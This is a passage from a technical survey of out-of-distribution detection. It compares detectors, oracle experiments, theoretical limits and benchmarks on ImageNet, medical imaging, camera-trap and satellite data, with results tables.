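AUROC can fall below 50% even when the held-out class is absent from all the training data. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of three image datasets in turn and fitted detectors to the unlabelled images of the other classes. They ran the detectors on raw pixels and on the features of a small autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

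Neighbourhood class leakage is a diagnostic that measures the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. It would be about 0.9 if ten equally common classes were completely mixed. Computed on raw pixels, it was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. AUROC was below 50% in 3% of the Fashion-MNIST tests and 43% of the CIFAR-10 tests, averaged over three detectors.

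Reversing the score would improve detection for some classes and worsen it for others, and users don't know in advance which kind of anomaly they will encounter. Ascárate and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the overlap before treating such a split as evidence of general detection ability. They didn't test pre-trained transformers, whose features usually separate classes much better than pixels do.

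Balachandran tried this overlap measure on the 52 CIFAR settings, and it distinguished leaks from clean splits no better than chance (AUROC 52%). The leaked classes formed tight clusters of their own, so their neighbours mostly had the same label. The measure detects classes that are mixed together, but all the leaks in these settings were distinct classes left in the detector's data, which Balachandran's diagnostic is meant to detect.

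### Which classes to remove

Even with a clean split, results depend on which classes are held out. In Balachandran's newsgroup tests, the choice of held-out group changed AUROC by 23 points, with the same type of network and the same detectors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the frozen 65B model wrongly accepted 20% of unfamiliar banking requests and 8% of unfamiliar travel requests. Averaging over several random choices of classes makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it hides this variation unless the study also reports results for each class.

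A benchmark can also control the difficulty deliberately. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which deals with texts connected in a network, has a language model choose OOD classes that are either similar to the remaining classes or as dissimilar as possible, depending on the prompt. The two results give a range, although what counts as "similar" depends on the model used to choose the classes.

As in the image tests, a model may have seen a class in pre-training even if the class was held out of fine-tuning. Claude may also have trained on CLINC150, which has been public since 2019. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests cover many topics, so the test does not depend on a few removed classes. But the requests are a fixed sample shaped by the prompts given to crowd workers, and users of a particular assistant may ask for quite different things.

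## The oracle experiments: how much a classifier's features and confidence reveal

A benchmark result shows how often a detector is wrong, but not whether a different score computed from the same network could do better. Li and colleagues tried to find out by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both ID and OOD images. They call it an oracle because it has information that a deployed detector lacks.

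Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. MSP, the maximum logit and energy measure how clearly one of the known classes fits an input, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure how unusual its features are. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. In their view, no adjustment of the score can fix this, because training a network only to tell the ID classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), makes the same argument.

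Two small networks illustrate the problem. One was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The other was trained to classify cars and trucks, and it was about as confident when it labelled dogs "truck" as it was on real trucks.

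### When confidence misleads

A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several ImageNet classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these images, then tested how well confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same source as ImageNet but show new classes. The AUROC was only about 60%.

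A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the other confidence scores. The table gives FPR95 for five of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
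|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

ID contamination inflates the Textures figures, since even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 24%. It probably also affects one of Li and colleagues' main examples, the "striped" class in Textures, on which every confidence score did about as badly as guessing. Some of the images in that class may show zebras.

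For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on the sentence pairs in MNLI. At the threshold that accepts 95% of MNLI pairs, the confidence scores accepted 95–96% of the pairs in SNLI, which is no better than guessing. They also accepted 83–88% of QNLI, whose examples pair a question with a sentence from Wikipedia. (The text of the paper puts the QNLI figure above 92%, but its table gives the lower range.)

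The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift from MNLI to SNLI is largely a covariate shift. The two datasets have the same three labels, and SNLI differs mainly in its source, image captions. Li and colleagues recommend that models handle mild covariate shift rather than flag it. QNLI is a better example because it is a different task, in which the labels mark whether the sentence answers the question.

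### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that some networks become more confident as inputs move farther from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

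If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where every logit is a straight-line function of α. For example, if the cat logit is 2α + 1 and the dog logit is α + 5, the two are equal at α = 4 and the confidence is 50%. At α = 10 the cat logit is 6 higher and the confidence is 99.8%, and as α grows further it approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Dividing the logits by a temperature slows the rise in confidence, but it still approaches 100%.

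Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from an input's closeness to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every logit approaches zero and the confidence falls toward 1/K for K classes.

The proof does not cover transformers, which aren't linear within regions because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation. A standard ViT also applies layer normalisation just before its classification layer, which limits the length of the feature vector, and therefore the size of the logits, however extreme the input is. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses how this operation stabilises fully connected networks. The theorem's scaling argument doesn't apply to text models, because their inputs are sequences from a fixed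 vocabulary.

Transformers can still be overconfident even though the theorem doesn't apply to them, because bounded logits can produce extreme probabilities. With two classes, a logit 20 higher than the other gives a probability of 99.9999998%. Hein and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. For images, they trained networks to be unsure about noise, which lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets.

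### What the oracle found

The oracle uses the same feature vectors as Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues trained it on some of the ID and OOD vectors and tested it on others from the same datasets. They call its remaining error, 100% minus its AUROC, irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

They also measured how much of the error comes from irrelevant features. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the ID and OOD features together. They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC on that OOD set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across two ResNets and two ViTs. For the ViTs, it nearly closed the gap between ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

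A simplified calculation shows why extra directions hurt detection so much. Suppose the ID features have 768 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD features have the same spread but a mean 3 units away along one direction. A linear reader that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 98%. Squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 768 directions. The shift adds an average of 9 to a sum with a standard deviation of about 39 across ID inputs, so AUROC is only about 56%. Keeping just 32 directions, including the useful one, would raise AUROC to about 76%.

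Knowing which directions to keep is difficult. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM, which rely on ID data alone, performed little or no better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance for the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD.

The oracle's error fell only slowly as models got larger. On ImageNet-OOD, it was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The best ordinary detector performed much worse than the oracle.

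### Is the oracle a fair yardstick?

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for a linear classifier's error. Suppose the ID features form two clusters, at −1 and +1 on a line, and the OOD features lie at 0. No linear classifier can rank these groups better than chance, but the distance to the nearest cluster separates them perfectly. A more flexible classifier might therefore do better than Li and colleagues' oracle with the same features, and another layer or network might contain information that these features lack.

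Some of the oracle's error may also come from ID objects in the backgrounds of test images, since Yang and colleagues did not search every background in ImageNet-OOD for them. If a tenth of the images contained one, a detector that judged images by the objects in them could reach an AUROC of at most about 95%, which is close to the limit found for DINOv2.

The oracle's score can also be misleadingly high, because the oracle trains and tests on the same OOD dataset and may learn to recognise that dataset instead of unfamiliar things in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by testing similar readers on OOD datasets not used to train them. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100. The table gives mean AUROC. The comparison score in the first row uses no OOD data and combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance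 of the distances to all classes.

| Detector | ImageNet, OOD set seen in training | ImageNet, OOD set not seen | CIFAR-100, OOD set seen in training | CIFAR-100, OOD set not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD training data | – | 89.1% | – | 80.8% |
| Linear reader of 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear reader of all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that used all the features scored about 20 points lower on unseen datasets than on those it had seen, and six points below the scoring method that used no OOD data. On ImageNet, it kept a small advantage over that method.

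The reader's 98.9% on ImageNet is suspiciously high. Bitterwolf and colleagues' contamination rates imply that a detector judging by ImageNet objects could average at most about 92.5% on the five OpenOOD sets used, so the reader must have used other cues to recognise the source of many images.

Lee and Kang traced much of the loss to information about specific classes. They gave a reader each image's distances to all the class means, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting kept the same numbers but hid which class each one belonged to. On ImageNet, the gap between seen and unseen OOD sets was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. For example, a reader trained on plant photographs could learn that images near certain classes are OOD, which wouldn't help it detect textures.

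They also derived a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the difference between the mean features of the new OOD set and those of the ID data, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the OOD sets used in training. For a linear reader,

Loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

The reader loses none of its separation if the new set shifts the features in the same direction as the training sets, and all of it if the two directions are at right angles. On ImageNet, the cosine of the angle θ between these directions averaged 0.42 for inputs that reveal class identity and 0.91 for inputs that hide it. The formula assumes that the ID and OOD features have the same covariance, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

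These results show that the gap between a detector and the oracle comes partly from the oracle's use of information about one test set, so the gap overstates how much a better general-purpose score could improve detection. They also support Li and colleagues' claim that the most useful features differ from one OOD set to another. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set caused no measurable loss, so this kind of tuning is still reasonable.

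Balachandran responds to Li and colleagues and reports a similar gap on fine-tuned transformers between a linear reader trained with OOD labels and the best detector without them. The gap was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 2 and 10 points on most near-OOD tests, and 29 points for the Mac hardware newsgroup. The comparison is not exact, because the reader used the 77 numbers obtained by switching off attention heads, while some of the detectors used ordinary features. In one test with news articles as the OOD data, plain Mahalanobis distance scored 94.0%, against 91.8% for the reader.

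Balachandran also reported that the gap grows as OOD data become more similar to ID data, but withdrew the claim because the measure of similarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.04 instead of −0.79.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Li and colleagues' deeper argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an input x is OOD satisfies

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

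where p(x) is the density of the ID data in their notation. This is the ideal density ratio turned upside down, so a model of the ID data again supplies only half of what is needed.

They illustrate this with numbers on a line. The ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow the same distribution centred on 2. Scoring each number by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that describes the ID data badly, with its centre far out on the negative side, detects OOD data better, with an AUROC of 92.1%, because it assigns higher density to smaller numbers.

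However, the wrong model works only because the OOD data lie on the positive side. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the true density would still give 85.5%. A developer who doesn't know which side to expect therefore has a good reason to prefer the accurate model. The example shows that density is not the best score when the OOD distribution is known, but it may still be a reasonable choice when that distribution is unknown.

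Density also depends on how the data are described. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, in which dogs and cats are equally common. A model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so every dog looks far more unusual than any cat. A model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" gives both the same probability. Density is therefore useful only after someone has decided which differences matter.

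Experiments with generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs, show the same tension. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ResNet-50 features, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fit the ID features less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A better fit also did not consistently help models of face photographs detect CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often denoise texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

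Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that density alone fails, but they defend density ratios as a principled method. The developer chooses a second distribution to stand in for the unknown OOD data. In Zhang's likelihood ratio, the original pre-trained model serves as that distribution.

### What can be learned from ID data alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on when a detector can have a mathematical guarantee. Detection is learnable in their sense, for a family of pairs of ID and OOD distributions, if one algorithm, given enough ID data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair. The best rule may depend on the OOD distribution, so the algorithm is compared with an oracle here too.

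This is generally impossible when ID and OOD data overlap. In the example of numbers on a line, suppose half the inputs are OOD. The best rule is to reject everything above 1 if the OOD data are centred on 2, and everything below −1 if they are centred on −2. An algorithm trained on ID data gets the same information in both cases, so it cannot match both rules.

Removing the overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are far too many possible images for that to help in practice. Detection is also learnable under more useful conditions, such as when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both class and style, as in far-OOD tests. Fang and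 colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results by relaxing the definition of learnability so that one sample size need not be enough for every distribution in the family. Even then, a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the ID and OOD data. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can then accept any input within τ of a training example, because no OOD input can be that close, and more data will gradually cover the ID region.

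Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. But the guarantee requires a gap in whatever space the detector uses, and there was no gap in the feature space of the network that mapped dogs to the same region as cats.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues tried several common remedies, including adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score. This combination helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

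Ensembles and Bayesian networks treat the parameters as uncertain and measure how much plausible versions of a network disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks with more ID data, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. They trained a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

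That experiment doesn't settle the question for whole networks. More ID data can determine the parameters of a small last layer, but large networks can make the same predictions on all the ID data and different ones elsewhere, so some useful disagreement might remain. Bayesian methods do weaken the effect that Hein and colleagues proved. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) reports that a Bayesian ReLU network's confidence far from the data approaches a constant below 100%, but the network doesn't necessarily assign equal probability to every class, as it should for an unfamiliar input.

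Outlier exposure had a clearer drawback. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while also training it to give low-confidence predictions on a separate set of outlier images. Detection improved on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, and it fell by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the same classes, including corrupted pictures and pictures from other collections. Training a network to give low confidence to a wide range of unusual images may also lower its confidence on unusual images of things it should recognise.

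Adding an "anything else" class worked only for OOD inputs similar to the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A serious system would use far more than two outlier classes, but Lee and Kang measured the same problem with whole datasets.

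Larger and more accurate models generally did better. Across 54 models, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, then varied more. Krumpl and colleagues saw a similar change at about 76% when they varied only the training recipe. In Li and colleagues' study, models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC with almost the same accuracy, probably because they had trained on the ImageNet-OOD images with their correct labels.

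### How useful is an imperfect detector?

A score can help detect unfamiliar inputs even if it doesn't measure unfamiliarity exactly, as long as it is usually lower for those inputs. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the maximum logit detected 55% of the ImageNet-OOD images while wrongly flagging 5% of in-distribution images. With the ResNet-50, it detected about 20%, still more than the 5% that flagging images at random would have detected.

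Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally improves detection and recommend it for supervised classifiers used for this purpose. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives an example with a modified transformer. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, pre-training on ImageNet-1K raised its AUROC from 85.0% to 91.3%, while accuracy rose by less than a point. With CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 84.2% to 86.9%.

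The reply is strongest when missing an OOD input leaves people no worse off than having no detector, and weaker when they relax other checks because they trust the detector. A developer who knows that a score catches 55% of one benchmark's images can't tell which new inputs it will miss. The missed inputs may all be of the same kind, like the dogs that the small network classified as trucks.

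## Tests on medical, wildlife and other field data

A developer who picks the leading detector on ImageNet or CIFAR assumes that it will also do well on tissue slides, camera-trap pictures or other data the system has to handle. A test of that assumption should use a shift that has occurred in practice, such as a new scanner, and OOD inputs that the system could plausibly receive. A hospital's tissue classifier may well receive an image of a rare tumour but is unlikely to receive a photograph of a cat. OOD inputs should also be about as rare in the test as they are in use, because their share affects what fraction of alarms are correct.

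Finally, a test should weight each kind of error by the harm it does, which AUROC does not do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are OOD. One detector misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 99 normal scans, while another misses 10 and wrongly flags 990. The second is better only if a missed OOD scan is more than about 30 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### OpenMIBOOD: three kinds of medical image

*OpenMIBOOD* adapts OpenOOD's approach to medicine. It has three tests, named after their ID datasets, and 14 datasets in all.

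| Test | What the classifier learns | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | To tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue, in one type of cancer | Two other scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with different stains |
| PhaKIR | To recognise instruments in gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments and operations, including robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
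| OASIS-3 | To tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

OpenOOD's full-spectrum version rewards a detector for accepting covariate-shifted images, but *OpenMIBOOD* rewards it for flagging them, on the grounds that hospitals often have too little training data to make a classifier robust to such shifts. Its CT scans, for example, show the same people as its MRI scans, with the same diagnoses, but count as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI scans is unlikely to read them reliably.

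The three classifiers are convolutional networks, pre-trained on ImageNet or on videos of human actions and then fine-tuned. The study compares 24 scores that require no further training of the classifier. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for eight of them, with OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results in the last column.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical mean | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
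| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 77.0% |
| ReAct | 57.4% | 48.4% | 70.2% | 58.7% | 77.4% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Maximum logit | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 76.5% |

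Mahalanobis distance ranks last on ImageNet-1K but second on the medical tests, while ASH falls from first to sixth. *OpenMIBOOD* plots the two sets of ranks against each other but gives no correlation. For these eight scores, the rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.57. Using OpenOOD's far-OOD results for ImageNet-1K instead gives −0.05. With only eight scores, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to stand out from chance, so neither figure is strong enough to show that the ImageNet ranking predicts the medical ranking or reverses it.

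The version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network did best of the 24 methods, with a medical mean of 96.1%. It had an unusual advantage because it learns the weight of each layer from both ID and OOD images. Those images came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, so the method resembles outlier exposure.

This method also seems to respond mainly to changes in equipment. It almost perfectly separated the ID slides from slides of canine tumours that came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse on another cancer whose slides came from the same scanner and institution as the ID slides. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which a new scanner changes but a new type of tumour may not. A hospital that relied on the 96.1% could therefore have a detector that flags new scanners well but often misses new diseases.

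Confidence scores failed in the surgery test because the classifier was often more confident about unfamiliar instruments than familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its mean confidence was 79% on in-distribution frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery.

Smoky frames produced a similar reversal, with an AUROC of 32% for MSP, but the data split may partly explain it. The clear test frames all came from one video that the classifier had not trained on. Four of the five videos that supplied smoky test frames had also supplied training frames, so apart from the smoke, the smoky frames may have resembled the training data more than the clear frames did.

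The study suggests that feature-based scores succeed because medical images vary less than ordinary photographs and belong to fewer classes, which may make the ID features more compact, but it leaves this explanation for future work. Its ID test sets are small, with 251, 427 and 181 images, and the average shifted or OOD dataset in the surgery test is 59 times as large as the ID set. In a clinic, by contrast, the large majority of images would usually be familiar.

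### Transformers on tissue slides

Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, included a vision transformer and avoided a change of source by taking the held-out classes from the same dataset as the training classes. They used one dataset with eight types of breast tumour and another with nine types of bowel tissue, and held out two or three classes at a time. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from several sets of pre-trained weights, including BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million captioned images from medical papers, and QuiltNet, trained on one million captioned images of stained tissue. The table gives AUROC for the held-out classes.

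| Pre-training | Breast, maximum logit | Breast, Mahalanobis | Breast, ViM | Bowel, maximum logit | Bowel, Mahalanobis | Bowel, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 58.9% | 60.5% | 63.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 73.7% | 77.4% | 79.0% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.2% |
| CLIP | 58.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | 78.5% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 74.2% | 83.4% |
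| QuiltNet | 59.4% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

ImageNet pre-training raised AUROC by 17 to 24 points, depending on the score and dataset. With the ImageNet weights, the three scores were within about five points of each other, so the weights mattered much more than the score. The best score also depended on the weights. On bowel tissue, the maximum logit was the best of the three with ImageNet and BiomedCLIP weights and the worst with the other weights.

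Pre-training on images similar to the test images did not always improve detection. QuiltNet's training images were the most similar, yet it did worse than ImageNet pre-training in every column. On the breast images, the networks that started from CLIP and QuiltNet were only 57% and 60% accurate on the known classes, compared with 95% for ImageNet, so the cause may be poor fine-tuning rather than poor features. Pathology pre-training did better on bowel tissue, where three ResNet-50 models pre-trained on 19 million pathology patches had AUROCs of 85–91% using ViM, compared with 84% for ImageNet pre-training.

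Oh and colleagues disagree with *OpenMIBOOD* about covariate shift. They argue that flagging every altered image conflicts with the aim of building classifiers that can handle alterations, so they tested failure detection instead, using artificial blur, colour changes and similar defects. Their measure is 100% for a perfect ranking of errors and 0% for a random one. On bowel tissue with the ImageNet weights, MSP reached 75%, ViM 52% and Mahalanobis distance 46%. MSP's advantage in the FD-Shifts failure-detection benchmark therefore also appeared on tissue images, although the defects were simulated.

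### Medical image-text models

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models that compare medical images with written descriptions. One task used photographs of the retina, with healthy eyes and diabetic eye disease as the ID classes. Glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration served as the semantic shift, ultra-wide-field photographs as the covariate shift, and 300 ImageNet pictures as far-OOD data. The other tasks used chest images and tissue slides.

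MCM had an AUROC of about 91% on the usual ImageNet test, but only 54–56% on the unlisted diseases when used with three models that classified medical images well. Ju and colleagues then replaced the plain class names with prompts that describe a disease at several levels of clinical detail, which raised the range to 63–71%. On ultra-wide-field photographs, the new prompts raised AUROC from 42% to 88%.

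With one of the models, however, the detailed prompts lowered AUROC on ImageNet pictures from 63% to 35%. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put all natural images into a single disease category with high confidence. General-purpose CLIP, by contrast, detected the ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 99% but could not classify the medical images, so its success on far-OOD data would be of little use to a clinic.

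### ImageNet-X, camera traps and satellites

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* moves in three steps from ImageNet towards field data. The first step, ImageNet-X, splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes. WordNet groups the classes under 558 parents, and the split divides each parent's classes between ID and OOD. Dalmatians, for example, are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. At least 116 parents have only one class, so not every OOD class has such a close relative among the ID classes.

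ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected photographs, corrupted images and renditions such as cartoons. It splits them by the same classes, so both the ID and OOD sets contain restyled images, and a detector cannot succeed just by rejecting cartoons.

The last step, Wilds-FS-X, uses two datasets in which the distribution shift arose in practice. iWildCam has pictures from wildlife cameras, and some of the test pictures come from locations that are not in the training data. A random selection of 91 animal classes is ID, while 90 others and a class for empty pictures are OOD. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, 31 ID and 31 OOD, and some test images come from different years than the training data.

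The table gives AUROC for six of the nine methods tested, all based on CLIP. The usual sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. CLIPN uses phrases that negate the class names, CoOp learns the wording of its prompts from 16 images per class, and NegPrompt also learns prompts for what each class is not.

| Method | Usual sets | Hard sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
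|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

The nine methods scored 14 to 35 points lower on iWildCam and 36 to 41 points lower on FMoW than on the usual datasets. NegLabel ranked first on both the usual datasets and iWildCam, while NegPrompt ranked first on ImageNet-X but last on iWildCam.

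The study reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, which use the same classes. It does not report one between ImageNet and the field data, but its AUROCs for all nine methods give these values:

| ImageNet test | Correlation with iWildCam | Correlation with FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sets | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Hard sets | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-X | −0.43 | 0.62 |

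With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and none of these does. The FMoW correlations are higher, but the methods' AUROCs on FMoW all lie between 51% and 56%, so their order has little practical meaning. The correlation between iWildCam and FMoW is −0.25, so a developer cannot replace the ImageNet ranking with a single ranking for field data.

CLIP's weakness on these images probably explains much of the drop. Given only the class names, it labelled 8% of the known iWildCam images correctly at familiar cameras and 15% at new ones. CoOp raised both figures to about 41%, yet its AUROC was five points lower than MCM's with the original prompts. By contrast, Adaloglou and colleagues found that accuracy closely predicted detection across CLIP models without fine-tuning.

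The cameras and locations in Wilds-FS-X are realistic, but its OOD classes are less so. It picks them at random, which removes common animals as well as rare ones, whereas a real training set is most likely to be missing rare animals. OOD images make up 64% of the iWildCam test and 56% of the FMoW test.

Insect surveys are a more natural source of new classes because many species have not yet been scientifically described. *TerraIncognita* (2025) describes Open-Insect, a benchmark with OOD species from other regions and a test set of species that are probably undescribed. *CUBE* (2026), which uses its Central American data, explains that the task is hard because an unknown insect may share its wing shape, texture and colours with a few known species, so the classifier confidently assigns it to one of them.

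### Deciding by meaning which images are OOD

A scene classifier trained on Places365 may label an ImageNet picture of a bed "bedroom". Most benchmarks would count the picture as OOD because it comes from another dataset and "bed" is not a Places365 class, even though "bedroom" is an acceptable label. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted ImageNet classes by meaning. Their intended use was tagging social network profile pictures with an existing scene classifier.

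In one version, the ID classes are the 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes closest to the Places365 classes in WordNet. In another, the ImageNet classes were labelled by hand, 356 as ID and 644 as OOD, and pictures from SUN were added. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50. OODL trains a separate detector on features from one of the network's layers.

| OOD test | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
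| House numbers | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, without classes shared with Places365 | 64.4% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet, with 140 related classes as ID | 62.3% | 66.3% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet and SUN, labelled by hand | 69.6% | 75.9% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

OODL was the best method until the hand-labelled test, where it was the worst. The other three methods kept nearly the same order across the tests. MSP was again the best at finding misclassified Places365 images, with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 71% for the maximum logit and 47% for OODL.

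Neither way of sorting the classes is fully reliable. WordNet's usual similarity measures do not capture the relation between an object and the scene where it belongs, such as a bed and a bedroom. Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge that the hand labels may reward the classifier's biases. The classifier often labels pictures of dogs "veterinarian's office", whatever the background. The test also uses research datasets instead of real profile pictures.

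### A harder benchmark for large pre-trained models

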